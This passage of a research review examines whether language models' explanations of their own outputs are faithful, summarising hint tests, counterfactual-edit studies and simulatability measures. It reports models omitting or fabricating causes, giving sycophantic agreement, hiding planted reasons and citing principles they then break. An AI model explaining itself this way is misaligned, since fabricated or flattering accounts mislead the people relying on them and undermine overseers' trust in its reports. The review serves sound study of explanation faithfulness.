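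Some evidence suggests that omissions can do more damage than errors. In a study that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of a music recommender that varied in how correct they were and how many of the causes they covered. Complete explanations with mistakes improved people's understanding more than correct explanations with gaps, although people trusted the ones with mistakes less. People liked the correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when given them. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than correctness, but they also advised designers not to overwhelm people. Their participants were trying to understand how a system worked in general, which takes more causes than answering a question like Ana's about a single decision.

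An explanation that includes every real cause and invents none can still mislead by misstating how much each one mattered. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies the ways language models deceive, has a category called pragmatic distortion. In reasoning, this covers arguments that sound valid but overemphasize the considerations on one side and downplay those on the other. The lender would do something similar if it told Ana that her debts were the main problem, when her income had lost her just as many points.

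These cases suggest that a follow-up question can distinguish selection from concealment or ignorance. If Ana asks whether her missed payment counted against her, an explainer that has access to the causes and was only being brief can say yes.

### An explainer that has to guess

People usually have to infer the causes of an event from what they observe and already know. Miller says openly in the review that an artificial agent explaining its own decision does not have to do this, because it "is certain of the causes of its decisions". The derivation depends on this premise, and the formal paper also assumes that the explainer knows the causal graph.

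This was reasonable for the systems Miller had in mind. The lender's program can look up its points, and a planning program can look up its goals. A language model has no comparable list. If it cannot access what caused its output, it is closer to an agent explaining somebody else's behaviour, another case in Miller's review. Miller says such an agent may need abductive reasoning, which means thinking of possible causes, judging how plausible each is and accepting the best.

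Let $\hat{C}$ be the causes that seem likely to the explainer. Selection now starts from the wrong place:

$$S \subseteq \hat{D} \setminus K \subseteq \hat{D} \subseteq \hat{C}$$

where $\hat{D}$ contains the seemingly likely causes that separate the fact from the foil. Nothing guarantees that $\hat{C}$ lies inside $C$, so $S$ can contain things that had no influence. Suppose the lender replaces its program with a language model, and the model refuses Ana because of her postcode. It knows from countless texts that lenders refuse people with large debts, and Ana has large debts. "Because of your debts" is then a fabrication, although it answers her question, tells her something new and would convince her adviser.

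Poor access also produces a different kind of omission. The points program left out Ana's missed payment but could have reported it on request. The language model leaves out the postcode because it was never in $\hat{C}$. If Ana asks about it, the model may sincerely deny that the postcode affected the decision, much as the shoppers denied that position had affected their choice.

The human preferences described in the last section are also more dangerous when the explainer is guessing. A preference for simple, unusual or familiar causes then influences what the explainer accepts as a cause, whereas if the explainer knows $C$, the preference affects only which truth the asker hears. This is the main reason Miller's account looks much less reassuring when the explainer lacks access.

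One medical case in *Walk the Talk?* (2025) may illustrate the difference. A Claude model's explanations omitted the patient's living conditions, the most influential factor, 84% of the time, but always mentioned the physical examination, which had hardly any effect. We would expect this if the reasons came from general medical knowledge. But the examination did have a small measured effect, so citing it was not strictly a fabrication. Almost anything in a prompt may have some influence on a language model, so whether a cited cause lies outside $C$ can depend on how small an effect we ignore.

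Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They planted a reason for leaving a particular item off a list in the models' reasoning traces. When asked why the item was missing, the models mostly gave unrelated reasons, which goes further than omitting the planted one.

Models probably have some access to the causes of their own answers. When other models tried to predict the answers of the best models Mayne and colleagues tested, seeing the explanations corrected roughly a third of their mistakes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found that a model's proposed edits changed its decision 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no such steady trend beyond fairly weak models, so greater size may not keep improving access. For a given question,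 then, $\hat{C}$ probably overlaps with $C$ to some extent, and the amount of overlap has to be measured.

### What Miller describes and what Miller recommends

Miller says several times in his review that the likeliest explanation is not always the best, but he is not thereby predicting that even an explainer with good access will fabricate. Some of these remarks describe people, and others advise designers. Advice about what a machine should do doesn't tell us what it will do unless someone builds or trains it to follow that advice.

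Miller first describes human explanation, reporting that people explain things for purposes other than passing on knowledge, including to persuade, and that the explainer and the asker may want different things. The remark that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better is advice, since it suggests that a designer might put persuasion first. Miller adds that the asker in this case still wants to understand the decision, so the explanation serves the explainer's goal over the asker's.

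Miller makes this choice clearer in a later passage on judging explanations. He says an agent that aims to give the most likely causes can use simplicity, generality and fit with prior beliefs to choose among them, but one that aims to build trust should place these qualities "beside or even above likelihood". An agent that aims for trust can therefore pass over the causes it has most reason to believe in and give an explanation the asker will find easier to accept.

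Miller makes truth a necessary condition of a good explanation, but as worded, the condition gives little protection against fabrication because the asker's beliefs can satisfy it. A footnote defines the relevant facts as "either true or considered likely by the explainee", that is, by the asker. Suppose Ana suspects that the lender turned her down because she changed jobs in the spring. The points program takes no account of jobs, but "because you changed jobs" still meets the condition. Miller may not have intended this. The surrounding discussion is about the *Challenger* seals, which were a likely cause rather than a known one, and the footnote may be there to allow for uncertainty.

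Miller also recommends that an agent keep a separate model of its own decision-making for use in explanations. This model could record when the agent detected certain features and when it settled on a category. Miller accepts that the model may only approximate the actual decision-making. An approximation can credit a feature that the agent ignored, so fabrication is possible here too. But a record made while the system runs is at least tied to what the system did, unlike a language model's learned knowledge of how decisions are usually made.

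Grice's maxim of quality, by contrast, rules out claims without sufficient evidence. Miller wants explaining machines to follow the rules of conversation, and a machine that has access to the causes of its behavior can easily follow this one. A machine without that access should disclose that, or present its reasons as guesses. Grice allowed speakers to break a maxim openly, as when someone asked about a meal replies that it was certainly healthy. That exception doesn't cover a convincing false explanation, which works only if the listener doesn't notice the violation.

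So Miller's review contains both a rule against fabrication and a reason to relax it. Neither is evidence of what language models do, but training could produce the behaviour that relaxing the rule would allow. If developers train a model towards replies that people rate highly, the model may come to favour whatever convinces people, even if no designer decided to put trust above likelihood.

Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute some of the plausibility of self-explanations to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them. A sycophantic explainer picks something its listener already believes, which is almost the opposite of what Slugoski's participants did when they picked something their partner had not heard. If Ana mentions her suspicion about changing jobs, an informative explainer will correct her and tell her about the guarantee, while a sycophantic one will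 tell her she is right.

### When people hear causes as reasons

Even an accurate statement of a cause can mislead, because people tend to hear it as a reason. Miller cites the psychologist Bertram Malle, who observed that we ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book but not for their "causes" for falling over. Giving someone's reasons suggests that they acted intentionally, based on beliefs and desires that made the action sensible from their point of view.

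*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* applies this to AI. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the chain of causes behind a model's decision from the intent people read into it. For example, if a system keeps translating "doctor" as a man, users may say it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation should get the causes right and that the model's behaviour should match the intent people will attribute to it. They call this aligned faithfulness.

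Jacovi and Goldberg's main examples are systems with two parts. The first selects words from a text, and the second makes a decision from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second part receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a system judging this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first part has learned that the word "Iran" often appears in bad reviews, so it has in effect already classified this one as negative. But people would object to that reason, and the developers trained the first part to imitate the words people pick. It therefore passes on "disappointed", and the second part classifies the review as negative, though the system would have classified it as positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

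Someone who reads the highlighted word as the system's reason will believe something false about the system, even though the deciding part saw only "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether real systems of this type could be passing information in ways that users wouldn't expect. They trained another model to guess the decision from only the positions of the selected words. For one system, it guessed right on 69% of film reviews, where chance would give 50%. They note that this shows only that nothing in the systems' design prevented them from using the positions to decide, not that they did so.

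They propose solving this with a more limited explanation. The system first decides from the whole text, then selects words that support its decision, and then checks that it would reach the same decision from those words alone. The user can take the words as evidence for the decision, but not as a full account of how the system reached it.

A language model that writes "I was concerned about your existing debts" is more likely to be misread in the same way, because it uses the first person and the words people use to give reasons. Even if the debts did cause the refusal, Ana may imagine a lender who worried about whether she could repay, and expect approval once she shows that her brother makes the payments. Whether that would change the decision depends on how the debts affected it, and the model's sentence is not reliable evidence of that. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations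 as arguments for people to assess. That would help Ana's adviser judge whether the refusal was sensible, but not find out what caused it.

### What to expect, and what else would predict it

Testing Miller's account on language models is difficult because a model could explain itself as people do for other reasons. It might be imitating human text, which is full of explanations. It might lack access to the causes of its behaviour and rely on general knowledge instead. Developers might also have trained it to say what people approve of. These possibilities are compatible with one another and with Miller's account, so a result supports the account only to the extent that they would not have produced it anyway.

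Imitation is the hardest possibility to rule out. A model trained on millions of answers to "rather than" questions will answer in the right form whether or not it has any information about itself. A better test than form is whether the difference it cites would have changed its output. A model that imitates people could also reproduce their fabrications, because people often give reasons for choices whose causes they don't know, and much of what they write about themselves may be fabricated in this way.

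If a model acknowledges a cause only when a follow-up question mentions it, the model may have been able to report that cause all along but left it out, as selection implies, or it may be agreeing with whatever the asker suggests. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ask about factors that had no influence as well as ones that did, because a yes about a real cause is uninformative if the model also says yes about factors that had no influence.

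A model may fail to report a cause because it cannot find it or because the cause would look bad. Comparing causes that are equally easy for the model to find but not equally respectable helps separate these explanations. Hao and colleagues found that models admitted to a planted reason more often when it sounded reasonable than when it was an outburst of hatred for humans. Both kinds of reason were in the reasoning trace, so lack of access alone does not easily explain the difference.

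Finally, Miller's account allows an explanation to be both satisfying and faithful. People judge explanations partly by simplicity and by fit with what they already believe, neither of which guarantees truth. But if all the causes an explanation could cite are real, the one people find most satisfying will also be faithful.

| Expectation | Does the social-science account alone predict it? | Do rival explanations predict it equally well? |
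|---|---|---|
| Answers follow the foil | Yes | Yes for the wording: imitation is enough, and approval training rewards answering the question. Neither ensures that the cited difference is real |
| Models omit causes but confirm them when asked | Yes, if the model knows its causes | Only in part: imitation and poor access predict the omissions, and approval training predicts agreement with any cause the asker suggests |
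| Models fabricate causes where access is poor | No: it needs the added premise that the model is guessing | Yes: poor access predicts it directly, and imitation of people who were guessing does too |
| Approval pressure makes omission and fabrication worse | No: Miller's remarks on trust permit this but do not predict it | Yes: approval training predicts it directly |
| Satisfaction does not track faithfulness | Only in part: people's criteria are not tests of truth, but an explainer with access can satisfy them truthfully | Yes: poor access and approval training both predict it, and more strongly |

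## Tests of contrast: which question models answer and whether their what-if claims hold

A model has to work out the foil, which people usually leave unsaid, before it can give the asker a useful contrast. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and famously said it was because that's where the money is. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the asker wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. A model that picks the wrong foil can give an equally unhelpful answer even if everything it says about its decision is true.

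### Guessing the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg wrote five scenarios in three versions each and gave all 15 versions to 200 people in the United States. In one version, Sally opens a window. Frank, not Sally, wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would help, but opening the window would not. About a quarter of the participants read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose from three options what the questioner had meant. The other three groups didn't see the why-question. One picked what could happen next, another picked the alternative closest to what Sally did, and the third picked what could have happened instead.

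People's choice of foil correlated most strongly with the answers to "what could have happened instead?" (0.82), followed by the closest alternative (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). Besch and Gerstenberg think learning the outcome changes which alternatives come to mind. Before Sally acts, Frank seems as likely as she does to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, the obvious alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

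The high correlation isn't very surprising, because "what could have happened instead?" is close to a definition of the foil. The weaker result for "what could happen next?" is more informative, because it suggests that an explainer who knows only what usually happens in such situations will often answer the wrong question.

Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the same material to four language models and collected 50 one-letter answers to each question. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice of foil matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 versions. ("70B" means 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and is a rough measure of size.) OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched in ten, Mistral 7B in six and Qwen2.5 7B in five. Random choice would match in about five.

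The models differed from people more in how closely their foil choices matched their judgments of what could have happened instead. Those judgments accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choices. When Besch and Gerstenberg compared each model's choices with its own judgments, the figure was 37% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Llama, 16% for Mistral and 3% for Qwen. They conclude that the models' choices overlap with human ones without resting on the same reasoning. That may be right, but the models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing. Fifty answers from one model are also not much like answers from 50 people, since a model may choose the same letter nearly every time.

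The scenarios were about other people's actions, so they don't show how well a model guesses the foil when someone asks about the model's own output. They are still a reason to follow Besch and Gerstenberg's advice and name the foil when asking a chatbot why. Most of the tests below fix the foil in advance, so the model doesn't have to guess it.

### Asking a model to change its own answer

Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A clinician could ask what would have to be different for the model to rate him as low risk. If the model's reply is that a reading of 110 would be enough, the clinician can change the number and ask for a new rating. Researchers call the model's reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

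Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used this kind of check in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* In their example, a model makes a recommendation about a résumé, then edits the résumé so that it would make the opposite recommendation. The researcher gives the edited version to the same model in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer doesn't influence the later one, and sees whether the recommendation changes.

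An edit is valid if it flips the answer, and minimal if no smaller edit would. Suppose the verdict on the 60-year-old changes at 110. Then 110 is both valid and minimal. A reply of 90 is valid but doesn't show where the threshold is, and a reply of 125 is invalid and could lead the patient to stop too early. Minimality matters for the same reason Lipton wanted the fact and the foil to have similar histories. If the model changes the man's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol at once, the verdict will probably flip, but the clinician won't know which change did it.

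Checking minimality is harder than checking validity, because it requires knowing every input that would have flipped the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this possible by using very small worlds. They described people by age and education, houses by area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each world had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could ask a model about all of them and map where its answers changed. They then measured how far a valid edit overshot:

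$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

Here $z$ is the original case, $z'$ is the model's edited version and $z_M$ is the nearest case that flips the answer. The distance $d$ is the average difference across features, after each feature is scaled to a range of 1. Suppose a model classifies a two-bedroom house as worth less than $1.5 million, and gives a five-bedroom version as one that would flip its answer. Bedrooms range from one to five and are one of four features, so this edit has a distance of $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 0.19$. If three bedrooms would have been enough, the smallest edit has a distance of about 0.06, and the excess is about 0.13.

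When the researchers asked only for an edit that would flip the answer, the models usually gave a valid one that was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, gave a valid edit every time in all three worlds. Its mean excess distance was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest one available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases.

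Asking for the smallest possible edit produced the opposite problem. Averaged over seven models, the share of valid edits for incomes fell from 97% to 36%. The valid edits were close to minimal, but most edits were too small to change the answer. No model found a smallest valid edit more than 32% of the time in any of the three worlds.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording, so unstable answers did not explain the failures. Trouble measuring distance could explain some of the weaker models' failures, but o3 picked the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials.

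The most likely cause is that the models weren't trying to predict their own answers. In 30 of its reasoning traces, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model never addressed whether an edit would change its own answer. It often wrote as if another model, which it could not examine, were making the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its share of valid edits only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

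These results also show why validity alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could flip the verdict on a small house by describing a mansion. Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people was that a self-report must be more accurate than what an outsider could say, and describing a mansion doesn't meet that standard. It would be much better evidence if a model could find the exact point at which its own verdict changes, but the models mostly failed to do that.

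### Why studies of these edits disagree

Other studies have reached different conclusions about the same kind of explanation. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested three small models on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on sorting food recalls into six kinds of hazard. The two larger models' edits flipped the answer for 94% and 95% of film reviews, but only 29% and 41% of food recalls.

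When the models failed on food recalls, they had often found the important word. The Gemma models put "salmonella" in bold instead of replacing it. Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which is a different hazard but still a biological one, so the answer stayed the same. The prompt had asked for a version that would flip the assessment, without saying to which of the other five classes. The researchers suggest that naming this class, called the foil in work on why-questions, would help.

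A later study by the same group, *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025), covered three tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters. It again found that many edits did not change the answer. As a remedy, the researchers used a setting that makes the model's output more varied, generated many candidate edits, and tested them until one worked. If 29% of candidates succeed and the tries are independent, nine tries give about a 95% chance of at least one success. This method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Testing ensures that the edit the user gets does flip the answer, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's ability to predict its own behavior.

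*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, by Giannis Kalyvas and colleagues, reports the most favourable results, including the gain of 12 percentage points for each doubling of model size. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one statement follows from another. On film reviews, averaged over three ways of prompting, the share of edits that flipped the answer rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen.

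The 12 points are an average and should not be projected onto larger models. With the simplest prompt, Llama's success on film reviews rose from 44% at 3 billion parameters to 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. Much of the trend on this task therefore comes from very small models gaining the basic ability to do it. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, whose models all seem to be past that stage, found no clear relation between general ability and success.

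| Study | Task and request | Edits that flipped the answer | Standard for a small edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randl and colleagues, 2024 | Food recalls, six classes, few words changed | 11–41% | Similarity to the original text |
| Randl and colleagues, 2024 | Film reviews, two classes, few words changed | 39–95% | Similarity to the original text |
| Mayne, Kearns and colleagues | Incomes, any edit | 97% on average | Distance beyond the nearest flip |
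| Mayne, Kearns and colleagues | Incomes, smallest edit | 36% on average | Distance beyond the nearest flip |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Film reviews, minimal edit, largest model in each family | 82% and 94% | Similarity to the original text |

Different standards for a small edit account for much of the disagreement. Kalyvas and colleagues call an edit minimal if it keeps most of the original text, but they acknowledge that it may not be the smallest edit that would work. Nobody can test every possible film review to find that one. Changing "dull" to "engaging" alters only one word but moves the review a long way from negative to positive, so it might be as excessive as the mansion by the standard applied to houses.

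The tasks also differ in how much a model needs to know about itself. To flip a negative verdict on a review, a model can write a version that seems positive to it, and the same judgment will probably lead it to classify that version as positive. It doesn't need to locate a threshold. The simplest prompt that Kalyvas and colleagues used gave the paragraph's classification and asked for a version that "the classifier" would label differently, without telling the model that the classification was its own. Keeping the original verdict in the same conversation raised the success rate by just under four points on average, so most of the models' success did not depend on recognising that they were explaining themselves.

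### Naming the factors that mattered

People are more likely to ask a chatbot what mattered most than to ask it for an edited input, and that question tests selection more directly. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had models match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and rate the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. After each decision, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers tested eight set-ups, four of which were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning.

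They scored each factor's necessity by how often the decision changed when they changed only that factor, and its sufficiency by how often the decision stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed the others. In 57.6% of cases in the adviser task, some factor the model had not named scored higher on necessity than one it had named. The figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. In the risk task, the figures were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency.

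The gap between the tasks is probably due partly to how the comparison works. Each client had 18 features, so the weakest of three named factors was compared with the strongest of 15 others. Each score came from only three trials, so at least one of the 15 was likely to score high by luck. A risky prompt, by contrast, contained only three or four risk factors, so there was seldom more than one unnamed factor to compare. The models' choices were also far from random. Across the 18 client features, the ones the models named most often were mostly the ones with the most effect, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity.

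More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name, but did not steadily improve how it ranked them. The share of adviser cases in which it left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. In the risk task, the share fell from 25% to 3%.

The errors in the risk task resemble the way people select causes. The models most often cited a jailbreak attempt, meaning an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the score. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the explanations may emphasise whatever seems most critical. People likewise prefer unusual or deliberate causes, as in the story about the icy road. But these models had been asked for the most influential factors, so a preference for striking ones made their answers wrong as well as selective. Imitating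 human explanations would produce the same preference, so the result doesn't show that the models select causes for the reasons people do.

### Predicting the next answer

Someone who asks about one heart patient may mainly want to know how the model will answer about the next. To test whether an explanation helps with that, researchers show an observer a question and the model's answer, and ask the observer to predict the model's answer to a related question. They then add the model's explanation and ask again. How well the observer predicts with the explanation is called the explanation's simulatability.

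Mayne, Kang and colleagues, whose heart patients opened this account, measure the improvement with a formula called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ and $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. The observer was wrong 20% of the time and is now wrong 14% of the time, so

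$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.86 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.30.$$

The explanations removed 30% of the errors. The same six-point gain would have given an NSG of only 0.12 if accuracy had started at 0.50, because there would have been more errors to remove. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means they made the predictions worse.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. In most pairs, the two questions came from real records that differed in at most two features. This avoided the medically impossible patients that artificial edits can create. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

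Explanations from each of the 18 models raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The benefit varied widely by subject, with an average NSG across models of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not help or made predictions worse. An NSG of 100% was not possible because the models sometimes change their answers at random. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 77.8%, and its explanations achieved 35.6%.

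People benefit from explanations in such tests too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and two language models to predict other models' answers to altered yes/no questions. Some of the alterations were based on Grice's maxims, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" Explanations improved the predictions of both people and models. The weaker predicting model gained about 0.31 in accuracy from explanations written after the answer, and the stronger one gained about 0.16. The stronger model could already guess many of the answers, so the size of the gain depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. This matters for the NSG results because the five predictors in that study were not the strongest models available.

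### Does it help that the model is explaining itself?

An explanation could improve predictions just by reminding the observer of relevant facts about heart disease. To check this, Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. That second model had no access to what had happened inside the first. Nisbett and Bellows made the same comparison when they asked people who had not read the job applicant's file to guess the readers' reasons.

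| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The advantages are from unrounded figures.) In every family, a model's own explanations were better than those from other models, even when the other models were stronger. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, this is some evidence of self-knowledge, and better evidence than the readers of the applicant's file provided. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this privileged access. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning trace, which a model can consult when explaining itself. But the Gemma models, which don't write a trace, also had an advantage, although it was the smallest.

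The outsiders' explanations were nevertheless about nine-tenths as useful, so most of what helped the observer was available to a model that knew only the question and the answer. The remaining advantage could arise without the model inspecting its own computation. If a model has learned to give cholesterol unusual weight, that weighting may shape both its verdicts and what it writes about heart disease in general. Its explanations would then predict its verdicts better than an outsider's would, even if it had no information about how it reached any particular verdict.

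### Explanations that mislead everyone

Some explanations misled all five predictors, which the average gain does not show. They made up 15.1% of the total for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that driving straight would kill four women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

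The principle applied equally to both choices, so it cannot explain why they differed. Only gender changed, as in the nursing example, and neither selection nor tact towards the listener justifies citing a rule that the model then breaks. The explanation is also easy to believe, since many people accept a moral difference between acting and failing to act. The model answered each version only once, so chance could have played some part in this case.

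The wider results give little support to the idea that models explain themselves worst when the real cause of an answer is embarrassing. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead every predictor when the two people differed in education or occupation, but differences in race, sex and age had almost no effect. The researchers think most misleading explanations arise because the model has difficulty describing how it uses relevant features, rather than because it is trying to hide bias. However, these models had no obvious reason to conceal anything, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold for a model that did.

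### Does an explanation contain enough?

*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) tests whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output, and reaches a more negative conclusion. A model answers a question and explains its answer, then writes other inputs that would fit the explanation and answers those. The new answers should resemble the original if the explanation included everything that mattered, so if they vary a lot, it left out something important.

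The explanations generally failed this test, even though the model itself had chosen the new inputs. Larger and more accurate models did little better. This contrasts with Kalyvas and colleagues, who found gains with size, but agrees with the NSG study, where the stronger models showed no steady trend.

The conflict with the positive NSG results is smaller than it looks. NSG is positive if an explanation helps at all, while the sufficiency test measures whether it contains enough information. An explanation that removes a third of an observer's errors still leaves two-thirds, so it can do well on NSG and badly on sufficiency.

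Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an explanation that doesn't completely settle the output can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, chest pain and an abnormal ECG might fully account for a model's verdicts on patients in their fifties but not for its verdicts on patients of all ages. Human explanations routinely rely on a limited range. "Because of your debts" was enough for Ana, whose other circumstances were fixed, but it would not tell a stranger whether the lender would accept someone with the same debts and a higher income. A selective explanation will often fail a test that varies the circumstances assumed to be fixed. It is therefore hard to treat the poor scores as evidence of fabrication, although they do show that readers should not treat such explanations as complete.

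### What predicting behaviour leaves open

All these tests compare an explanation with what the model does when the input changes, so researchers must decide which changes to make. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume a model will treat similar inputs similarly if its reasoning is similar. Language models often violate this assumption, since even removing a comma can change an answer. An explanation of a medical verdict might be right about the symptoms and still appear to fail the test because the new question had different punctuation.

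Measuring how often an answer changes, instead of checking it once, deals with some of this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that an edit to a prompt will change how often a model behaves in a certain way. The researchers count a claim as true when the edit makes the behaviour more common or less common by 50 percentage points or more, and as false when the change is 15 points or smaller. One true claim was that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes whether a model misstates the function's range. Repeated tests can detect influences like this, which few people would think to mention in an explanation.

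Repetition does not show whether an explanation correctly describes the steps inside the model. Explanations that models wrote for one another improved predictions almost as much as self-explanations did, even though their writers had no access to the computation they were explaining. A high NSG therefore cannot show that an explanation reports how the model reached its answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues treat predictive value as the test of faithfulness, and suggest that developers could train models to write more predictive explanations. Such training would reward a model for describing its behaviour well, whether or not it described the steps correctly.

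That could matter in cases outside the test. A model that adds up a patient's risk factors and one that compares the patient with typical cases from its training might agree on every patient tested, then disagree about a patient who has many mild risk factors but doesn't resemble a typical case. An observer who had relied on a wrong account of a model's steps would have had no warning that their prediction for this patient would be wrong.

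## Tests that plant a known influence and check whether it is mentioned

When an explanation fails a what-if test, researchers often can't tell which cause it left out, because they don't know everything that influenced the answer. They can avoid this problem by adding an influence themselves. If they tell a model that a professor favours answer C, and the model switches from A to C, they know one cause of the switch and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

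### How a hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a typical test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which are models that write a trace and whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects without help. It then answered them again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, which Young had picked at random. Young kept only the cases in which the model dropped its first answer for the hinted one, and calculated

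$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and mentioned the hint}}{\text{all cases where the model switched to the hinted answer}}$$

The hints point to wrong answers because a model might reach a right one without help. Researchers also discard the cases in which the answer didn't change, because an explanation doesn't need to mention a hint that had no effect. Young's five written hints changed the answer about a third of the time, which left 10,276 cases.

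Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They made one answer attractive for a reason unrelated to the question, for instance by putting the correct answer to every worked example in the same position. According to Young, such features shifted the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention this influence in their explanations.

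Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning traces, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that in that study, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. These rates are low, but models without a reasoning trace seem to do worse. Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives.

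### What counts as a mention

The simplest way to decide whether a text mentions a hint is to search it for keywords. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second paper on the same runs, searched for "professor", "expert" and "authority" when the hint was a professor's opinion, and for "metadata", "source" and "tagged" when it was a tag in the question. This method misses paraphrases, but it can also overcount mentions. A trace thousands of words long might contain "source" for reasons unrelated to the hint. A trace also counts as mentioning the hint if it copies out the question, including the professor's opinion, and never refers to that opinion again.

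A third paper shows that the measured rate depends on the classifier. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) had three automatic classifiers judge the same 10,276 traces. The first searched for set phrases and found mentions in 74.4%. The second ran the same search but passed the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third used a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, which gave a figure of 69.7%.

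| Hint | What it tells the model | Phrases plus panel | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier answer | The model itself chose C in a previous conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
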